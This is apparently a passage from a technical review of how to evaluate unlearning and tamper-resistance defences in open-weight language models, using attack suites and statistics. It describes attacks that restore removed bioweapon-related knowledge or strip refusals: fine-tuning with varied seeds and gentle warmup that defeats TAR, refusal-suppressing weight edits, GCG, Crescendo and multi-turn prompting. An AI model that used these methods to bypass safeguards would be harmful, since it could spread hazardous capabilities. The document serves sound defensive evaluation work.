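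There was already a sign of this in the first version. The most harmful attack scored 0.88 on the undefended model and 0.87 on the one with CRL, so almost all of the benefit came from lower scores for less harmful attacks. For this defence, the highest score under light attacks predicted the average under heavy attacks far better than the average under light attacks did.

TAR held up better. In the current version, the TAR model still refuses 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Models trained with CRL and the other three defences refuse about as rarely as the undefended model. But the first version reports that TAR had lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 44% to 16% before any attack, not far above guessing. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient grading raised the score only to 24%. As with the TAR models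 in the unlearning experiments, it is hard to tell whether the result reflects resistance to tampering or damage to the model.

The results of unrelated fine-tuning may have been misleading here because it weakens refusals only as a side effect. Harmful examples directly train a model to answer harmful requests, unlike novels or encyclopedia articles. A defence could therefore slow the accidental loss of refusals but still fail against deliberate training. Similarly, in the twelve-method benchmark, RMU withstood training on mathematics problems but not relearning.

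The lower score after unrelated fine-tuning could still matter to a developer whose customers adapt a model for ordinary business, because those customers might accidentally remove fewer of its refusals. But only one model of each kind was tested, so part of the difference between 0.35 and 0.26 may be chance. A developer whose model weights anyone can download would also need to run the malicious attacks, for as long and with as many examples as a determined attacker could manage.

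## Using one attack, or a few, in place of a full suite

If one attack recovers knowledge that a developer claims unlearning removed, an evaluator can reject the claim without running a full suite, provided that the attack didn't supply the knowledge itself. A failed attack doesn't establish removal, because a different one might have succeeded.

A little probability gives an idea of how much reassurance a failure offers. Let $h$ be the evaluator's initial probability that the knowledge is still in the weights. Suppose the attack succeeds on a share $s$ of models that still have the knowledge, and never on a model that has lost it. After one failure, the probability that the knowledge remains is

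$$\frac{h(1-s)}{h(1-s) + (1-h)}$$

With $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.8$, this probability is 64%. If a second, equally strong attack also fails, and its failures are unrelated to those of the first, the probability drops to 26%. If the second attack always fails on the same models as the first, it stays at 64%. An evaluator can use either of two attacks that always agree, but gains nothing from running both. To certify removal, an evaluator needs strong attacks that succeed on different models.

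### Forecasting the worst prompt from a few attacks

Che and colleagues tested how well the results of a few attacks predict the worst result from prompting. They fitted linear regressions to the 65 unlearned models, using recoveries from a small set of attacks to predict each model's largest recovery under any of six prompting attacks. The six were the five public attacks and the private one from the UK AI Security Institute.

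The researchers tested each formula by fitting it to models from seven of the eight unlearning methods and forecasting the models from the eighth, repeating this until every method had been left out once. A random split would have made forecasting much easier, because checkpoints from the same training run would have appeared in both the fitting and test sets. Leaving out a whole method imitates the situation of an evaluator who receives a model made in an unfamiliar way, but it doesn't test whether the formula works outside the Llama family.

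The paper measures success with a modified version of $R^2$, the share of variation that a formula explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y_{\text{train}})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the largest recovery from prompting on held-out model $i$, $\hat y_i$ is its forecast, and $\bar y_{\text{train}}$ is the average of the largest recoveries on the models used for fitting. A value of 0 means the formula did no better than predicting $\bar y_{\text{train}}$ for every held-out model.

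With four attacks as inputs, the main text reports $r = 0.77$ for the best set of only prompting attacks and $r = 0.83$ when the set may include tampering. The corresponding plot shows $R^2$, so these numbers may be $R^2$ values rather than correlations. Allowing tampering increases the variation explained by about 10 percentage points if they are correlations, and by 6 if they are $R^2$ values.

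Part of that gain comes from having more combinations to choose from. The researchers withheld one prompting attack at a time from the inputs, which left five ways to choose four prompting attacks but 330 ways to choose four attacks of any kind. The 330 include the five, so the best result among the 330 can't be lower, and it would probably be higher even if tampering added no information.

Che and colleagues point out another feature of the test that makes tampering results look less useful for prediction. GCG and AutoPrompt were the two most effective prompting attacks, and their results correlate at 0.88. When the researchers withheld one, they usually still had the other, which gave similar results. A new attack may resemble none of the known ones, and tampering results could then be more useful. The remaining prompting attacks also counted toward the maximum that the formula had to forecast,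 so its inputs sometimes included the value it was predicting.

The paper also ranks sets of three attacks by their typical forecasting error.

| Attacks used as inputs | Typical error, in points | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, PAIR, embedding attack | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Human prompt, AutoPrompt, LoRA fine-tuning | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| BEAST, AutoPrompt, LoRA fine-tuning | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| GCG, PAIR, unrelated fine-tuning | 4.7 | 0.82 |
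| Human prompt, embedding attack, LoRA fine-tuning | 4.7 | 0.69 |

The paper prints the first error as 0.0453%, but that would be less than one exam question, so the figures must be fractions of 1. The differences between the five sets are too small to identify a best one. $R^2$ ranks the sets differently because it depends on how far the held-out models lie from the training average. An error of 4.5 points gives an $R^2$ of 0.80 if that distance is typically 10 points, but only 0.44 if it is 6.

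Every set in the table contains a tampering attack, which Che and colleagues take as support for mixing different kinds. This is weak evidence, because 200 of the 220 possible sets of three from the six prompting and six tampering attacks contain at least one tampering attack. Five sets picked at random would all contain one about 62% of the time. More surprisingly, LoRA fine-tuning on biology text appears in three of the five sets, even though its success correlates poorly with that of prompting. One possible reason is that its success indicates how much knowledge a model has left to regain, which makes the other two results more informative in the formula.

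An error of 4.5 points is large for this purpose. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of forecasts fall within about 9 points of the truth. Prompting recovered between 1 and 14 points from the best checkpoints of the eight methods, so a forecast of 5 points would be consistent with all of those results. An evaluator could use such a formula to decide which models to test more thoroughly, but not to replace the tests.

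Che and colleagues also predicted the result of each prompting attack separately and averaged the accuracy. Adding tampering attacks to the predictors did not consistently improve this average. The researchers suggest that prompting attacks work in similar ways and so predict one another well. To forecast how well a typical prompting attack will work, an evaluator does better to run another prompting attack than a tampering attack.

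### What another attack costs

Saving compute is a poor reason to stop after one attack. Che and colleagues counted at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes for brief fine-tuning, 224 forward passes for pruning, and 600 forward and backward passes for each activation attack, compared with thousands of forward passes for a GCG search.

The nine listed fine-tuning settings, including the longer runs, add up to 226 steps, which is fewer than the number of passes in one activation attack. Those steps process about 2,600 passages. A passage is longer than an exam question and a backward pass takes more computation than a forward one, so all nine settings together probably take about as much computation as a single prompt search. An evaluator with enough compute to run GCG once therefore has enough to fine-tune in several ways.

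### One attack is many settings

Fine-tuning is a large family of attacks that differ in training text, learning rate, number of steps and random seed. Che and colleagues tried nine fine-tuning settings on the best TAR checkpoint, and only one recovered more than 10 points. An evaluator who picked one of the nine at random would have had an eight in nine chance of missing that setting.

TAR is an example of how misleading tests in a few settings can be. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to prove robust under the testing considered, which included up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and 28 simulated adversaries. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated some of these attacks on the public TAR model from which knowledge of bioweapons had been removed.

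They first ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. The original figures fell within the range of the repeats, so the paper probably reported its results accurately but had unlucky runs.

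Five runs may not be enough either. If a setting succeeds on one run in five on average, all five runs will fail 33% of the time. An evaluator would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason why some settings failed. In the first few steps of fine-tuning, the TAR model produced extremely large gradients and its prediction error rose sharply. They suspect that the resulting updates broke the model. When they began the training more gently, the attack succeeded consistently. A low score after an attack can therefore mean that the attack broke the model before it could recover any unlearned knowledge, so an evaluator should retest the model's general ability after the attack.

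Averaging also made the defence look stronger in the original results. In the biology tests, 20 of the 28 adversaries fine-tuned on the same dataset with different settings, and the paper's main table gives the mean over all 28. Suppose 24 attacks leave a model at 25% and four raise it to 65%. The mean is 31%, which looks like near-complete resistance, although an attacker needs only one of the four stronger attacks.

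The question format is a setting that can also change the result. An earlier TAR model scored about 25% in the standard WMDP format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its answers. The later TAR model didn't have this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

These findings concern models from 2024, but later work found the same problem with other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested safety-trained models hardened against fine-tuning with either TAR or another defence, SEAM. SEAM trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities. The researchers made a small, direct edit to the weights to suppress refusals, without any fine-tuning.

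A single random setting of this edit made the SEAM model comply with 4% of one set of harmful requests. The figure rose to 73% when Kuo and colleagues tried 96 settings and counted a request as successful if any of them worked. That count somewhat overstates the attack's success, because a real attacker would have to recognise the useful answer among 96. But one setting, chosen by its results on other requests, achieved 58%. On the TAR model, a setting chosen in the same way achieved only 6%, compared with 26% for all 96, so no single setting could replace the full search.

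*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that testing resistance to fine-tuning is not enough for open-weight models, because users can also change the prompt or the model's internal activations with far fewer resources.

### Recovering knowledge or teaching it

Trying more settings makes success more likely, but some successes may come from teaching the model the information in the forget set, especially after long fine-tuning on it.

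One way to avoid teaching the model the answers during fine-tuning is to use text that shouldn't contain them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on its retain set, which covers knowledge the defence was meant to preserve, and recovered much of its score on WMDP-Bio. The retain set consists of biology text, so fine-tuning on it may have taught the model a little, but this is unlikely to account for most of the recovery.

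Deeb and Roger control the overlap more strictly by training on some facts and testing on others. Some of the standard WMDP questions share the same facts and others test skills, so they made a filtered version. They divided it into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the model on four, and tested it on the fifth.

In their control test, a model that had never seen the invented birthdays still scored 31.2%, slightly above the guessing rate, but luck could explain most of the difference. Their procedure tries six learning rates, records the score after each of six passes through the data, and keeps the highest. If those 36 scores were independent and each came from guessing on 314 questions, the highest would be about 30% on average.

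An evaluator could use such a control model to estimate how much of a gain comes from teaching. If $A_u$ is the unlearned model's score on the untrained facts and $A_c$ is the score of a model that never had the knowledge, the amount recovered is roughly

$$\left(A_u^{\text{after}} - A_u^{\text{before}}\right) - \left(A_c^{\text{after}} - A_c^{\text{before}}\right)$$

If the unlearned model rises from 27% to 50% and the control rises from 25% to 31%, about 17 points of the unlearned model's 23-point gain are recovery. A suitable control is usually hard to find, but the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could serve as controls for unlearned versions of the model they trained on unfiltered data.

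Splitting the facts can fail if unlearning hid each one separately. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation by teaching a model invented birthdays, then making it forget only some of them. Its score on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it back to 83%. The test therefore worked in one deliberately difficult case, though they caution that knowledge may be hidden differently in practice.

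The test was less successful on ordinary unlearning of invented birthdays. For gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, the score after retraining was less than 35% of the original model's, compared with at least 88% for knowledge from the model's original training. This may be because fine-tuning stores new facts more superficially, making them easier to remove. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for real knowledge.

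### The highest score over several prompting attacks

If outsiders can reach a model only through prompts, the obvious substitute for a full suite is to run several prompting attacks and keep the highest score. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) did this in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* with GCG, DIA and Crescendo. The last two don't need the model's weights and use a second language model to write and refine the prompts. DIA inserts an invented conversation, while Crescendo builds up to its request over several turns.

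They tested ten models made by unlearning biology from Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B with five methods. OrthoGrad, the only method not described earlier, removes the part of each unlearning update that would interfere with the retain set.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before attack | GCG | DIA | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 25% | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| Llama, ELM | 33% | 49% | 26% | 25% |
| Llama, NPO | 29% | 54% | 25% | 25% |
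| Llama, SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 25% | 25% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32% | 36% | 31% | 26% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 27% | 49% | 46% | 54% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25% | 52% | 27% | 25% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 46% | 41% | 28% | 34% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 31% | 47% | 28% | 30% |

An evaluator who ran only Crescendo would have found nothing wrong with the Llama model unlearned with OrthoGrad, but GCG raised its score by 35 points. Across the ten models, the correlation between recovery under GCG and recovery under Crescendo is only 0.31, and it drops to 0.12 without the Zephyr SimNPO model, whose score fell under every attack. Both correlations are far below the 0.78 to 0.97 that Che and colleagues found between prompting attacks. However, each of their attacks had to find one text that worked for every question, and most of their models were checkpoints from the same few training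 runs, so the high correlations may not apply to more varied prompts or models.

However, one prompting attack, GCG, could have replaced this particular suite with little loss. It had the highest score of the three attacks on nine of the ten biology models and eight of the ten cybersecurity models. On the other three models, it was at most 5 points below the highest score. Either of the other two attacks would have been a bad substitute for the suite.

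The exception was ELM on Zephyr, where Crescendo reached 54%. The same model's score also rose from 27% to 56% when Diamant and colleagues put ordinary school and college biology questions with their answers before each test question. Most models unlearned with other methods stayed near the guessing rate or fell towards it. A suite with neither worked examples nor conversation would have underestimated how easily prompts could restore the ELM model's knowledge.

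The official worst-case score is the maximum across attacks, and it leaves out the score before any attack. The Zephyr SimNPO model scored 46% without an attack, but its official worst case is 41%. The maximum should include the score without an attack, because an attacker can always ask the question normally.

The researchers also had to drop PAIR, the attack in which a second model revises the prompt, because its prompts often contained hints or partial answers. Like fine-tuning, a prompt can therefore supply new information as well as recover knowledge the model still has. Che and colleagues made such leaks less likely by requiring one text to work across many questions.

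Diamant and colleagues interpret the Llama RMU model's low maximum score, 28%, as robust erasure. But the model's MMLU score had dropped from 60% to 40%, and its score on 100 new questions about harmless biology topics close to the forgotten subject had dropped from 100% to 26%. The prompts may have failed because unlearning had damaged the model's knowledge of biology in general.

### Conversations over several turns

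An ordinary conversation can also work as an attack, even unintentionally. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested 14 unlearned models made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. In one experiment, the user asked the model to reconsider its answer. In another, the model discussed several related biology questions with a simulated user, who confirmed or corrected each answer, before it was given the test question.

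| Model | Gain after being asked to reconsider | Gain after biology conversation | MMLU before conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 16.5 | 0.5 | 24.8% |
| Llama, NPO with KL penalty | 26.2 | 7.2 | 28.4% |
| Llama, RMU | −0.1 | −2.5 | 55.2% |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 4.0 | 8.5 | 23.9% |
| Zephyr, NPO with KL penalty | 9.7 | 10.1 | 23.6% |
| Zephyr, RMU | −2.8 | −5.7 | 54.3% |

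The gains are in points on WMDP-Bio. The KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original model's. The gains from the two kinds of conversation correlate at 0.34 across all 14 models, and at −0.17 without the two RMU models. With so few models, neither correlation differs significantly from zero, so the gain from one kind of conversation is little help in predicting the gain from the other.

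In a third experiment, the user told the model that its first answer was wrong, and the model had to choose from the other three options. A model that guesses would score 50%, since it gets 25% right at first and then a third of the remaining 75%. The Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO scored 70% to 76%, so they had evidently kept much of the knowledge. The Llama RMU model scored 54%, slightly above guessing. An evaluator who compared these scores with the usual 25% guessing baseline would greatly overestimate the recovery.

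Damage to the models' general abilities makes the results harder to interpret. The models that recovered most scored close to guessing on MMLU, so they had lost nearly all ability to answer exam questions. Conversation may have restored some of that general ability, including the ability to answer biology questions. RMU preserved MMLU scores and resisted the conversation attack, but a conversation about biology lowered the Llama RMU model's MMLU score from 55% to 23%. Its low biology score in that test may therefore reflect this general loss of ability rather than a lack of biology knowledge.

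### Choosing attacks for an open-weight model

Suppose a developer wants to release the weights of a model whose WMDP-Bio score fell from 70% to 27% after unlearning, and claims that the knowledge is gone. The evaluator could begin by briefly fine-tuning the model on harmless biology text, since a single step of this fine-tuning undid much of the unlearning for most methods in the 65-model study. If the score rises to 52%, the evaluator can reject the claim without running other attacks.

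If it rises only to 31%, the evaluator should vary the fine-tuning rather than switch to another attack. Changing the seed alone was enough to defeat TAR, so the evaluator should repeat each setting several times, try both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and increase the learning rate gradually at the start of some runs. MMLU scores after each run would show whether the attack had damaged the model's general abilities.

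Suppose that longer fine-tuning on the forget set then brings the score to 45%. The fine-tuning could have taught the model the facts again, so the evaluator trains it on some of them and tests it on the rest, as Deeb and Roger did. If the score on the untrained facts also rises well above that of a control, the claim fails. If it doesn't, the evaluator still needs attacks that involve no training, since Kuo and colleagues used such attacks to get past defences against fine-tuning. When the concern is what people could do with the model, the suite should also include fine-tuning followed by supplied text, the combination that defeated O'Brien and colleagues' strongest models.

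If every attack fails, the evaluator can report which attacks the model withstood and how much effort went into them. Qi and colleagues compare this to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it.

### Choosing attacks for a prompt-only model

Now suppose the developer will offer the same model only through a chat window, and requires the model's score to stay below 40% under any prompt. The evaluator should first ask the questions in more than one format, because changing the format alone raised the earlier TAR model's score from 25% to above 45%.

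The next attack should be a gradient-guided search such as GCG, which the developer can run because it has access to the weights. Outsiders couldn't run this search directly on the model, but it was the strongest of Diamant and colleagues' three attacks on 17 of 20 models. Worked examples and a multi-turn attack should follow, since both did better than GCG on Zephyr with ELM. Asking the model to reconsider takes almost no effort and recovered up to 27 points in Pan and Wang's study.

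Suppose the model scores 27% without an attack, 34% with GCG, 29% with worked examples and 31% after a conversation. The evaluator should confirm the 34% maximum on questions that weren't used to choose the prompt. That maximum is only 6 points below the limit. Che and colleagues' forecasts of the worst prompt were typically off by 4.5 points, even though the forecasts already included some of the attacks in question, so 6 points is a thin margin for untried prompts.

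Brief fine-tuning on biology text can help here, because it recovered at least as much as the best public prompt on 64 of 65 models. If it brings this model to only 37%, and the developer didn't train the model to resist fine-tuning, the evaluator has a reasonable case for release. If it brings the model to 62%, the knowledge is easy to restore, though this doesn't prove that a prompt could restore it. The evaluator should then spend more effort on prompts before accepting 34% as the worst case.
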